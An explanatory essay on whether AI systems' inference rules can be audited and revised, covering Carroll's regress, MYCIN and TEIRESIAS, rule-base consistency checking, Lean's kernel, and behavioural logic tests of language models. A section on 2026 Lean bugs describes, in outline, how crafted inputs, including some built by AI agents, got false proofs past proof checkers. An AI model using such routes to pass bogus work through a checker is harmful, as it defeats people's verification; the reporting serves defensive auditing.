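# Can an AI System's Inference Rules Be Audited and Revised from Outside?

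## What is an inference rule, and where does an AI system keep one?

An inference rule is a pattern that permits a step from premises of one form to a conclusion of another, whatever the subject matter. The premises are the statements an argument starts from, and the conclusion is the statement it reaches. People regularly apply such rules without naming them. Computer programs apply them too. A tax program working out an exemption and a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) answering a legal question both move from some statements to others by some kind of pattern. A bad pattern produces the same mistake wherever it is applied, and correcting one answer doesn't correct the others. This is why people are interested in auditing a system, which means finding out which rule it applies and whether that rule is the right one, and in revising the rule itself.

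Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are absurd, but the argument is valid because true premises of that form would guarantee the conclusion. The opposite case matters more to anyone checking a machine, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, which makes a right answer weak evidence of a good rule. For example, all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true when the example was new, but the argument is invalid, since the same form would let us conclude that the Earth is a basketball because all basketballs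 are round and the Earth is round.

Introductory logic books call an argument "sound" if it is valid and its premises are true. Mathematical logicians apply the word to whole formal systems, and their use is the helpful one here. A rule or formal system is sound if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. We therefore use "sound" only for rules and systems, and call arguments valid or invalid.

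### Four conditional forms

In the statement "If the shop is open, its lights are on," the clause after "if" is the antecedent (P in the table) and the other clause is the consequent (Q). People commonly draw four kinds of conclusion from such a statement when they add a second premise.

| Form | In letters | Second premise | Conclusion | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If P then Q; P; so Q | The shop is open. | Its lights are on. | Yes |
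| Modus tollens | If P then Q; not Q; so not P | The lights are off. | The shop is closed. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | If P then Q; Q; so P | The lights are on. | The shop is open. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | If P then Q; not P; so not Q | The shop is closed. | The lights are off. | No |

Counting the possible situations confirms the last column. The shop is open or closed and the lights are on or off, which makes four situations, and the conditional excludes only the one where the shop is open and the lights are off. If we learn that the shop is open, the lights must be on. If we learn that the lights are off, the shop must be closed. But if we learn that the lights are on, the shop could still be open or closed, and if we learn that the shop is closed, the lights could still be on or off. A cleaner working after hours with the lights on is a counterexample to both unsound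 forms.

This count is a truth table written out in words. In an e-mail headed *Re: Lewis Carroll*, Rapaport (2010) reports the philosopher Wisdom's argument that a rule such as modus ponens can be justified only in this way, by the fact that it preserves truth, and not by a further chain of arguments.

Affirming the consequent is unsound as a deduction but often a decent guess. Most lit shops are open, so somebody who walks towards the lit window is not being foolish. An examiner therefore has to know whether the system was making a deduction or a guess. The wording of an inference also does not always show its form. "Tony is a tiger" follows from "Tony is a ferocious tiger", but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "Clinton is a duck" does not follow from "Clinton is a lame duck". A reader must decide what form a piece of ordinary language has before saying which rule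 it exemplifies.

### Why a rule is not one more premise

A system that lacks a rule does not acquire it just by having the rule added to the statements it already accepts. Lewis Carroll showed why in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has a short argument from Euclid in his notebook. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that those two sides are equal to each other.

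The Tortoise accepts A and B and declines Z. It has not yet accepted, it explains, the hypothetical C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, the Tortoise cheerfully agrees, and C goes into the notebook. But the step from A, B and C to Z relies on another hypothetical, D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and then asks for E. Months later the pair are still at it, a thousand and one steps in, with several million to come. Writing $C_0$ for A and B together, the notebook fills up like this:

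$$C_1 = (C_0 \rightarrow Z), \quad C_2 = ((C_0 \wedge C_1) \rightarrow Z), \quad C_3 = ((C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge C_2) \rightarrow Z), \ \ldots$$

Z turns up inside every new line and never on a line of its own.

The same thing happens in a computer file that contains the sentences "If the shop is open, its lights are on" and "The shop is open." Adding modus ponens to the file as a third sentence doesn't make the computer print "The lights are on." Some procedure outside the list of sentences has to take statements of the form "If P, then Q" and "P" and write out "Q."

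Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, traces this diagnosis to Bertrand Russell, who separated "therefore" from "implies". On this view, an argument is a different kind of thing from the matching conditional statement. Pavese finds the diagnosis correct but incomplete, because it does not explain what following a rule is. If following a rule is only a disposition to make the right steps, the account restates what it was meant to explain. If it means being guided by a grasp of the rule, applying a general rule to a particular case looks like another inference, which threatens a "revenge regress". Pavese proposes that whoever gives an argument presupposes that the conclusion follows, rather than asserting it as an extra premise. No answer has been generally accepted. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their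 introduction to a collection of papers on the dialogue, count more than 120 years of discussion without an accepted resolution.

The modest lesson still holds. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, states it as the claim that not all rules can be treated as further premises, and adds that Carroll's argument does not show which rules there must be, or how many. The modest lesson is enough for an examiner to start with. A system may contain a perfect statement of a rule and never apply it. A user who types "do not affirm the consequent" into a chatbot has added a premise, and whether the chatbot's next step changes depends on whatever turns its premises into conclusions.

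### Code, weights and text

In older AI systems, and in much ordinary software, that procedure is code somebody wrote. A rule-based system usually has a rule base, which is a list of conditionals about some subject, and a program that applies them. Engineers call these conditionals "rules", but in Carroll's terms each one works more like a premise. The inference rule is what the program does with it, typically modus ponens. Anyone with the source files has access to both parts. The same is true of a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows a fixed list of rules.

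A neural network has no such list. It consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection carries a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built an early and very small example that took the root of a verb as input and produced its past tense. An output unit $i$ adds up what reaches it from the input units $j$:

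$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j a_j w_{ij}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of input unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection between the two. Suppose three input units have activations 1, 0 and 1, and their connections to one output unit have weights 0.5, 2 and −0.2. The net input is 0.3. The unit compares this sum with a threshold, and the further the sum exceeds the threshold, the likelier the unit is to switch on.

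The past-tense network started with all its weights at zero and was trained on roots paired with their correct past tenses. If an output unit stayed off when it should have been on, the training procedure slightly raised the weights from all the active inputs and lowered the unit's threshold. If the unit came on wrongly, the procedure lowered the weights from those inputs. Nobody entered the rule "add -ed", but Rumelhart and McClelland report that the network came to behave in accordance with it. They also report that its progress generally followed that of children, who go through a period of saying "camed" after having used "came" correctly. They compare the result to a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. A rule describes the honeycomb's shape, but it isn't written anywhere in the wax. The same point applies to patterns of logical inference,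 although forming a past tense is not one.

Their network had a single layer of adjustable connections. Modern networks stack many layers, each a group of units that takes input from the previous group and passes its activations to the next. In a large language model, the first layer receives numbers standing for pieces of text, and the last produces a probability for every possible next piece. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with each input. So if the model has a rule for conditionals, the weights hold the lasting part of it, and the activations show how it is applied in a particular case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the company's Claude models as having learned their own strategies during training, which are spread over billions of computations for each word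 and which the developers cannot read.

The last place to look for an inference rule is the text a model writes. Many current models produce a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that precedes the answer and may include a sentence such as "the lights are on, so the shop must be open." *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a scheme that breaks this text into claims, links each claim to the premises it relies on, and attaches a label from a fixed list of permitted rules. A claim that no rule on the list yields counts as merely stated. Whoever applies the scheme supplies the labels, since the model seldom names its rules. The model takes its own earlier sentences as input, so they can affect what it writes next. But Carroll's distinction still applies, because a sentence in the chain of thought is one more line in the notebook, and the weights carry out the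 move to the next sentence. How accurately the text reports what produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

### Which rule, sound or not, without exception, and open to change

Suppose somebody tells a model that if a shop is open, its lights are on, and that the lights are on. The model replies that the shop is open. It may have committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It may have read "if" as "if and only if", as people often do in conversation, which would make the inference valid. Or it may have guessed from what shops are usually like. The reply is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't establish which rule the model applies.

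More replies narrow the field without closing it. Pavese models a rule as a set of ordered pairs, each joining some premises to a conclusion, and this makes the difficulty exact: any record of behaviour contains finitely many pairs, and endlessly many different sets include them all. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, bring the philosopher Saul Kripke's version of the problem to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Everything they have done so far fits addition, and it fits "quus" equally well:

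$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Asked for 68 plus 57, someone following the rule for addition says 125 and someone following the rule for "quus" says 5, but nothing in the past record determines which rule a person was following. As Barman and colleagues present it, Kripke's solution is that a community's ongoing practice of correction settles which answer is right. A model under test, however, is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed set of judgements about fixed cases.

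Some philosophers would say that a machine cannot follow a rule on its own. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), for example, argues that output matching the pattern of addition is rule-following only if it belongs to a practice in which others can correct and justify it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) holds that whether artificial agents "follow" a rule or merely "accord with" it depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that the structural facts are the same either way. Those structural facts are enough for an audit. The examiner supplies the standard, such as modus ponens, and asks whether the system's steps accord with it and what in the system makes them do so. This settles what counts as correct, but the system may still depart from the standard in an untested case.

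Once somebody has identified the rule, they can check its soundness on paper. The after-hours cleaner is a counterexample to affirming the consequent whether or not any machine uses that rule.

A system can have a rule and still misapply it. A person who knows how to add will make mistakes on a long column of figures, and nobody concludes that they were computing quus instead. Barman and colleagues propose looking at how performance declines, since a system that has the rule but runs short of memory or precision should get worse gradually. The models they plotted were close to perfect on sums within the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature often moved the collapse to longer sums but didn't eliminate it. Barman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned regularities tied to the training range. The inference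 is reasonable but not conclusive, since they also cite work showing that success on longer sums depends heavily on how a network represents the position of each digit. A fault in that representation could cause a sudden drop in accuracy even if the model's procedure for adding is otherwise fine.

Whether anyone can change the rule is separate from the other three questions. An unsound line in a rule base may take ten seconds to fix, while a network may apply a sound rule that nobody knows how to find or change. Correcting an answer also does not necessarily correct the rule, since a model that now gets the shop example right may still affirm the consequent about medicines.

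### Examiners and access

An outside examiner is a person, body or program that checks a system without relying on that system's own verdict. "Outside" refers to this independence, so a proof checker qualifies, and a team within the company that built the system may too. What an examiner can find out depends on its access. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, including the chain of thought if the provider displays it. White-box access also includes the weights and internal activations.

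An examiner with white-box access to a rule base can nearly settle which rules it holds, because people wrote them to be read. With a neural network, the same access gives the examiner an enormous quantity of numbers. Anthropic has always had full access to its own models, yet it wrote in 2025 that it does not understand how they do most of what they do. An examiner may also be allowed to inspect a system but not to change it. Someone with a complete copy of the weights may find a fault and repair it in the copy, but the version that answers the public stays the same until its operator replaces it.

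## How are rules audited and revised when they are written down?

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules that specialists have supplied. One of its rules, number 184, comes to this in ordinary English:

- IF the organism's category is unknown,
- and its Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test) is negative,
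- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it can grow with or without oxygen,
- THEN there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The 0.3 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied the rules by working backwards from a possible conclusion. To test whether an organism was *Pseudomonas*, it looked up the rules with that conclusion, then looked for other rules that could establish the conditions of those rules.

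### Finding a fault with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS so that a medical expert who couldn't program could correct MYCIN. The expert could type HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion, or WHY to see what a question was for. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) reproduces a session in which MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of a blood infection. The expert typed that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus* were missing. The session then went as follows.

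1. TEIRESIAS printed Rule 184 as the source of the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. The expert approved the rule but replied that it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have known the category: Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.
2. TEIRESIAS printed two rules that might have established the category and marked the condition that had stopped each one. Rule 050, for example, required an infection caught in hospital. The expert found both rules correct and answered that a rule was missing.
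3. The expert typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS turned its two conditions into four, with the wrong meaning, and the expert corrected them in an editor.
4. TEIRESIAS compared the result, Rule 383, with a summary of the existing rules about category. Rules that mentioned the infection and the site of the culture usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. The program proposed a condition about this, the gastrointestinal tract, and the expert accepted it.
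5. TEIRESIAS reran the consultation on the stored answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list and the two missing bacteria appeared, so one new rule had removed three errors.

The conditions of the demonstration favoured the method, because Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the log gives the expert's name as "Dr. Davis". The demonstration shows that the method works on a real rule base, but not how often a practising physician would find a fault that nobody had planted. The same questions would also lead the expert to a rule that was wrong rather than missing, since the expert could reject any rule on the screen and edit it.

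TEIRESIAS made the rules easy to find but left the medical judgement to the expert, who sometimes needed information the rules did not contain. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that MYCIN's rules often omit the causes behind them. The rule for prescribing carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, for instance, leaves out the fact that the two drugs work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A reader can see what such a rule recommends but cannot tell from it whether the recommendation is right. Davis reports that old rules sometimes astonished MYCIN's own experts because they seemed to make little sense, which is why TEIRESIAS required a written reason for every change.

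The comparison in step 4 also measured only whether a new rule resembled the old ones, so if the old rules shared a mistake, it would have pulled new rules towards that mistake. Davis acknowledges this danger. The procedure also relied on the inference engine working correctly. An expert could report that the answer was wrong although every rule looked right, but Davis offered this option only as a last resort, for a possible bug in the engine.

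### Checking rules against one another

Rerunning a consultation tests a new rule on one patient. ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system that advised physicians treating cancer patients under experimental protocols, came with a checker that needed no patients at all. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a chapter based on their 1982 article, define the four faults it looked for:

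- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give conflicting results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- **Missing rule:** a situation requires a conclusion and no rule supplies it.

The checker gathered all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context. It then listed every combination of the values in their conditions and recorded which rules applied to each. For example, in an invented set of seven rules for a drug dose, Rule 1 covers normal blood counts in any treatment cycle, and each of the others covers a single combination.

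| Blood count | Cycle | Rules that apply, with their doses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 1: full; 2: full | Rule 1 subsumes rule 2 |
| Normal | Later | 1: full | No fault |
| Low | First | 3: half; 4: three-quarters | Conflict |
| Low | Later | 5: half; 6: half | Redundancy |
| Very low | First | 7: no drug | No fault |
| Very low | Later | (none) | Missing rule |

Suwa and colleagues describe a check of real rules for dosing Cytoxan in one combination of chemotherapy drugs. The rules used three conditions with two values each, giving eight possible cases. The checker found one redundant pair of rules, one conflicting pair and two cases with no rule. Rules 80 and 76 also gave different doses in the same situation, but they did not conflict, because Rule 76 was a default that ran only when the ordinary rules had failed.

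Of the three kinds of overlap, only conflict is always an error. Redundancy did little harm in ONCOCIN, where the first rule to succeed settled the matter, although somebody might later change one copy and forget the other. In MYCIN it would distort the result. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors $x$ and $y$ for the same conclusion as

$$x + y(1 - x)$$

so an accidental copy of Rule 184 would raise the evidence for *Pseudomonas* from 0.3 to 0.51 with no new fact about the patient. A missing rule may be a false alarm too, since no rule needs to cover pregnant men.

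While ONCOCIN was being built, the checker found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked, and conflicts that usually came from a rule filed under the wrong context. Even a false alarm helped once, when the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions and the discussion that followed revealed that several yes/no conditions were really alternative values of one condition.

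But the checker compared rules only with other rules. If rule 7 in the table specified a fatal dose, the checker would still report no fault, because no other rule contradicts it. Later checkers had the same limit but looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes Lockheed's CHECK, which also detected unnecessary conditions and circular chains, in which a conclusion is used to help derive itself.

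### Why XCON became hard to change

Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure the computers it sold. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), report that it grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and the company designed a new rule language, RIME, for XCON's successor. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback to emerge after the system went into use was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

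Anyone at the company could presumably have read any one of those rules, but a rule's effect depends on the others. In the TEIRESIAS session, adding Rule 383 removed *Pseudomonas* from the diagnosis, even though the rule did not mention it, because Rule 184 applied only while the category was unknown. The ONCOCIN method would not have revealed this connection. Rule 383 concludes something about category and Rule 184 about identity, so they would never have appeared in the same table.

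A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, not counting longer chains. Davis describes the effect of a changed rule on the rest of the knowledge base as a difficult problem that he had considered only briefly. Certainty factors make the problem harder, because it is often unclear what would count as an inconsistency between two rules that each offer partial evidence. In practice, people who change such a rule rerun stored cases and look for new mistakes, which leaves any case that wasn't stored unchecked.

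### Proof checkers and their kernels

A proof checker has few inference rules and they seldom change, but every proof depends on them, so examiners focus on the inference engine, which people using TEIRESIAS assumed was correct. Adding a theorem is also safer than adding a rule to MYCIN, because proving a new theorem never invalidates an earlier one.

The most influential design comes from LCF, a system that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Their programming language treats "theorem" as a type of data, like "number" or "text", and lets only a small set of functions, called the kernel, produce data of that type. Other code, such as a search procedure or a language model's output, can make a theorem only by calling those functions. A faulty search procedure may therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel and the programming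 language work correctly.

The kernel function for modus ponens carries out this rule:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash P \rightarrow Q \qquad \Delta \vdash P}{\Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash Q}$$

The sign $\vdash$ means that the statement on its right has a proof from the assumptions on its left, and $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ are sets of assumptions. Suppose some code passes the function two theorems, "if the shop is open, the lights are on" and "the shop is open". The function checks that the first theorem is a conditional and splits it into its "if" and "then" parts. It compares the "if" part, symbol by symbol, with the second theorem. They match, so it returns the theorem "the lights are on", along with the assumptions behind both inputs.

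If the code tries to affirm the consequent by passing "the lights are on" as the second theorem, the function compares it with "the shop is open". The two differ, so the function returns an error and creates no theorem. An examiner can read the few lines of code that do this and see that they are correct. The assumptions may still be false, so the kernel keeps them attached to the result.

Under the LCF design, trust in a theorem rests on how the program made it. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, instead requires the system to write out each proof in full, in a form that a simple independent program can check. Someone who distrusts the original system can then write their own checker.

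Lean, the proof checker behind much recent work on machine-written mathematics, has both a kernel and exportable proofs, as its chief architect de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, describes. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Modus ponens is then just the application of that function:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
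```

Lean checks that `h` takes a proof of P and that `p` is one. If someone supplies a proof of Q in place of `p`, Lean rejects the line. Its kernel also checks definitions of new kinds of data and decides whether two complicated expressions are equal by definition, so there are more places where bugs can occur.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. No human can read that much, so checking the proof depends on Lean's kernel. The kernel could have bugs of its own, but according to the article, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The best-known independent version is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, borrows part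 of its design from the official kernel. Lean's developers also recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

Several faults, all found by people working with AI models, came to light between July and September 2026 and tested this arrangement. The usual way to demonstrate a kernel bug is to prove False, the statement that can never be true. Everything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept any statement. This gives examiners a much clearer test than any MYCIN's experts had.

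The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found the first gap with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and checking with comparator avoided the problem. The developers fixed it by adding a check to the kernel.

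The next fault was more serious because comparator did not stop it. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Kumar's disproof had passed both Lean and nanoda.

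In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes an account of the bug. The written rule was sound, but the kernel's code skipped part of it. Lean lets users define new types of data with parameters. When one such type appeared inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary definition, which could leave out a parameter that none of the data used without checking it. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have caught the bad parameter, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel.

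Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28, and the developers posted a fix an hour later. Although nanoda checked the skipped parameter, an older version had an unrelated bug that let this proof through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and nanoda's fix was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. The kernel bug also affected lean4lean, which had copied the official kernel's treatment of these types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

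Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes each one.

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel's test for equality by definition never wrongly accepts a pair, but it sometimes fails to recognise an equal one. It might confirm that A equals B and B equals C while failing to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored its successes in merged groups, which added the missing answer. The result of a comparison then depended on which comparisons had come before, and a crafted input used this to build a definition whose parts disagreed. The kernel now stores each pair separately. Nanoda caught both of the attacks that an OpenAI agent built on this fault.
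- **An uncertain answer treated as "no".** Lean restricts what anyone can extract from a proof. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it answered that it was not, and so skipped the restriction. It now rejects such cases. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too, while lean4lean is believed not to have the fault.
- **An overflowing counter.** The software that manages Lean's memory counts the uses of each object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum, corrupt the object and obtain a proof of False. Lean now freezes any object whose counter overflows. Kernels that do not run on Lean's own runtime were never affected.

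A fault can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The security company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0.

Cross-checking with separately written checkers would have stopped most of these attacks, but nanoda shared one fault with the official kernel and had a different one that let the Collatz proof through as well. The newspaper's argument therefore needs a qualification, because the number of checkers matters less than how independently people wrote them. Some researchers go further and use one proof checker to prove another correct.

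All three of Selsam's routes need a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to a mathematician who checks only their own ordinary Lean code. That is less reassuring when the proof comes from a model, since Kumar's false disproof was AI-assisted.

Revision is easier here than it was for XCON. The developers can correct the kernel in one place, and anyone with the stored proofs can run them through the corrected version to see which still pass.

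## Can tests of behaviour show which rule a system applies?

Anyone can read the function for modus ponens in Lean's kernel. A language model has no such function, so an examiner with black-box access has to infer its rules from its answers. A single answer, like the one about the lit shop, fits several explanations, so the examiner needs to ask questions that the model would answer differently depending on which explanation is right.

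### Keeping the form and changing the rest

The usual method is to write many arguments of the same logical form and vary the subject, the phrasing and the order of the premises. Nonsense words are especially useful. If a model accepts the argument "if the glim is torvish, it is plonk; the glim is plonk; therefore it is torvish", it can't be guessing from general knowledge, because the words are made up.

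Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) built a test of this kind with 10,720 items in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. They combined 48 sets of content, each in both ordinary and nonsense vocabulary, with 14 phrasings and eight argument forms, and removed 32 faulty items. The phrasings range from "If the cube is little, then it is yellow" to "Being little guarantees that the cube is yellow". The eight forms are modus ponens, modus tollens and the two fallacies, each with a positive and a negative rule ("then it is not yellow"). Half the arguments are valid whether the rule is positive or negative, so a model can't score well by reacting to a "not" in the rule.

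One test item states that a desk is pink if it is cool and that the desk is pink, then concludes that it is cool. The model has to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid without writing out any reasoning, and the right answer is 2. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, averaged between 97% and 99% correct on three samples of 256 items, including one sample written entirely in nonsense words. Whatever procedure they use for one-step conditionals doesn't depend much on the subject matter.

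The test needs invalid arguments as well as valid ones, because a model that always answers "valid" gets full marks on valid arguments. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most of the 29 models it tested on arguments about what is probable leaned towards a fixed "yes" or a fixed "no", which their overall accuracy concealed. Only nine scored above 0.5 on a measure called the competence floor, and Anthropic's Opus reached 0.57. A competent reasoner could dispute some of the principles behind the questions, but the count was still nine after a recalculation that allowed for this.

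Including false items doesn't help if a model can identify them without applying the rule. Kean and Boix-Adsera found this flaw in a second test of their own, in which a model reads statements such as "All cumps are plints" and "Hannah is a blint" and then decides whether Hannah is, say, a snick. In an early version, every question with a false answer asked about a category that appeared nowhere in the statements. A model could answer all 800 questions correctly by checking whether the category appeared, and Qwen scored 99.8%. Kean and Boix-Adsera then rewrote the false questions to use categories from the statements, so that a model that reversed "all A are B" would get some of them wrong. On the new version, Qwen's score fell to 73.6%, while Gemma scored 98.9%.

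### How copying can pass for logic

A shortcut can also imitate a rule of logic much more closely than a word search does. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives an example that uses two mechanisms earlier researchers found inside language models, neither of which has anything to do with validity. One suppresses any name that has already occurred twice in a text and outputs the name that is left. The other, an induction head, finds the last place where a word occurred and copies what came after it.

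Suppose a model contains only these two mechanisms and receives the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". Ann's name has occurred twice, so the model writes "Sam". It then copies the words that followed "Sam" before, "made dinner". The result, "Sam made dinner", follows from the text by modus ponens. The same two steps also give the valid conclusion for "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch", and for "Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner", each followed by "Ann had lunch". An examiner who tried these four forms would find no mistakes.

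With a different second premise, the prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". Sam's name is now the repeated one, so the model writes "Ann" and then "had lunch". It has affirmed the consequent, using the same steps that produced the valid conclusions.

Applying the mechanisms to all four conditional forms shows which questions are worth asking. The first premise in each row is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner."

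| Second premise | Sound rules | Copying | "If" read as "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. |
| Sam did not make dinner. | Ann did not have lunch. | Ann had lunch. | Ann did not have lunch. |
| Sam made dinner. | Nothing follows about Ann. | Ann had lunch. | Ann had lunch. |
| Ann did not have lunch. | Nothing follows about Sam. | Sam made dinner. | Sam did not make dinner. |

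The modus ponens row does not distinguish the three columns, although it is the most natural question to start with. Affirming the consequent separates the sound rules from the other two columns, but an examiner needs one of the rows with "did not" to tell those two apart.

Chan and colleagues tested modus ponens and affirming the consequent on 13 base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. They made 7,600 prompts of each form from 20 pairs of names and 380 pairs of activities. Most of the models completed most prompts of both forms with the copied sentence. A few did so less often because they made copying errors, such as "Sam makes dinner" or "Ann had dinner", not because they had detected the fallacy.

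These results fit the copying account but don't prove it, because a model that treats "if" as "if and only if" would give the same answers to both sets of prompts. They do show that a test with only valid forms would have been misleading. Chan and colleagues refuse to call the invalid completions fallacies, because a base model is trained to produce likely text, not correct conclusions. For an audit, what the completions are called matters less than whether their steps depart from the sound rule, which they do. Chan and colleagues also warn, more importantly in practice, that findings about base models may not carry over to models trained further to follow instructions. Kean and Boix-Adsera's two models do follow instructions, and they marked the great majority of invalid arguments as invalid.

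### When a conclusion is believable

People accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. Many readers would accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The flaw is obvious if cats replace roses, although the form of the argument is the same. Researchers reported the effect in language models in 2022, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026).

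To measure it, a test needs valid and invalid arguments with both believable and unbelievable content. The SemEval-2026 competition for language researchers used 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations, and scored each system as

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

where CE is the size of the content effect. A system that believability doesn't influence keeps its full accuracy as its score, while a content effect of 1 divides the accuracy by about 1.7.

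In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) added nonsense as a third kind of content. They tested five models on reasoning about obligation and permission, such as inferring "You are permitted not to attend" from "You are not required to attend". OpenAI's GPT-4o, answering directly and without examples, got 94% right with believable content, 87% with nonsense and 72% with content that contradicts common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

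Part of that gap comes from the answer key. Three of the eleven patterns involve "or", and logicians and ordinary speakers disagree about them. Standard logic permits the step from "You must post the letter" to "You must post the letter or burn it", but most people find it absurd, and the key marks it invalid. Without those three patterns, the detailed results show GPT-4o scoring 96% on believable content and 86% on unbelievable content, a gap of 10 points instead of 22.

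All five models tested by Ozeki and colleagues show the effect, including Microsoft's Phi-4, which they describe as an exception that did best on unbelievable content. Their detailed results put Phi-4 at 88% on believable content and 76% on unbelievable, so the summary table seems to have swapped the two figures. The paper's tables for arguments with two premises give identical figures for affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent in every cell, presumably by mistake, so nobody can use them to find out which fallacy a model commits.

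GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57% of the time, but it always accepted the logically equivalent contrapositive, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Some items expressed permission as "You can choose to take care of your health". In its written reasoning, GPT-4o took this to mean that taking care of your health is optional, which is a reasonable reading of the English but doesn't follow from an obligation. The low score may therefore reflect the wording more than a faulty rule, and an examiner would have to rephrase the items to find out.

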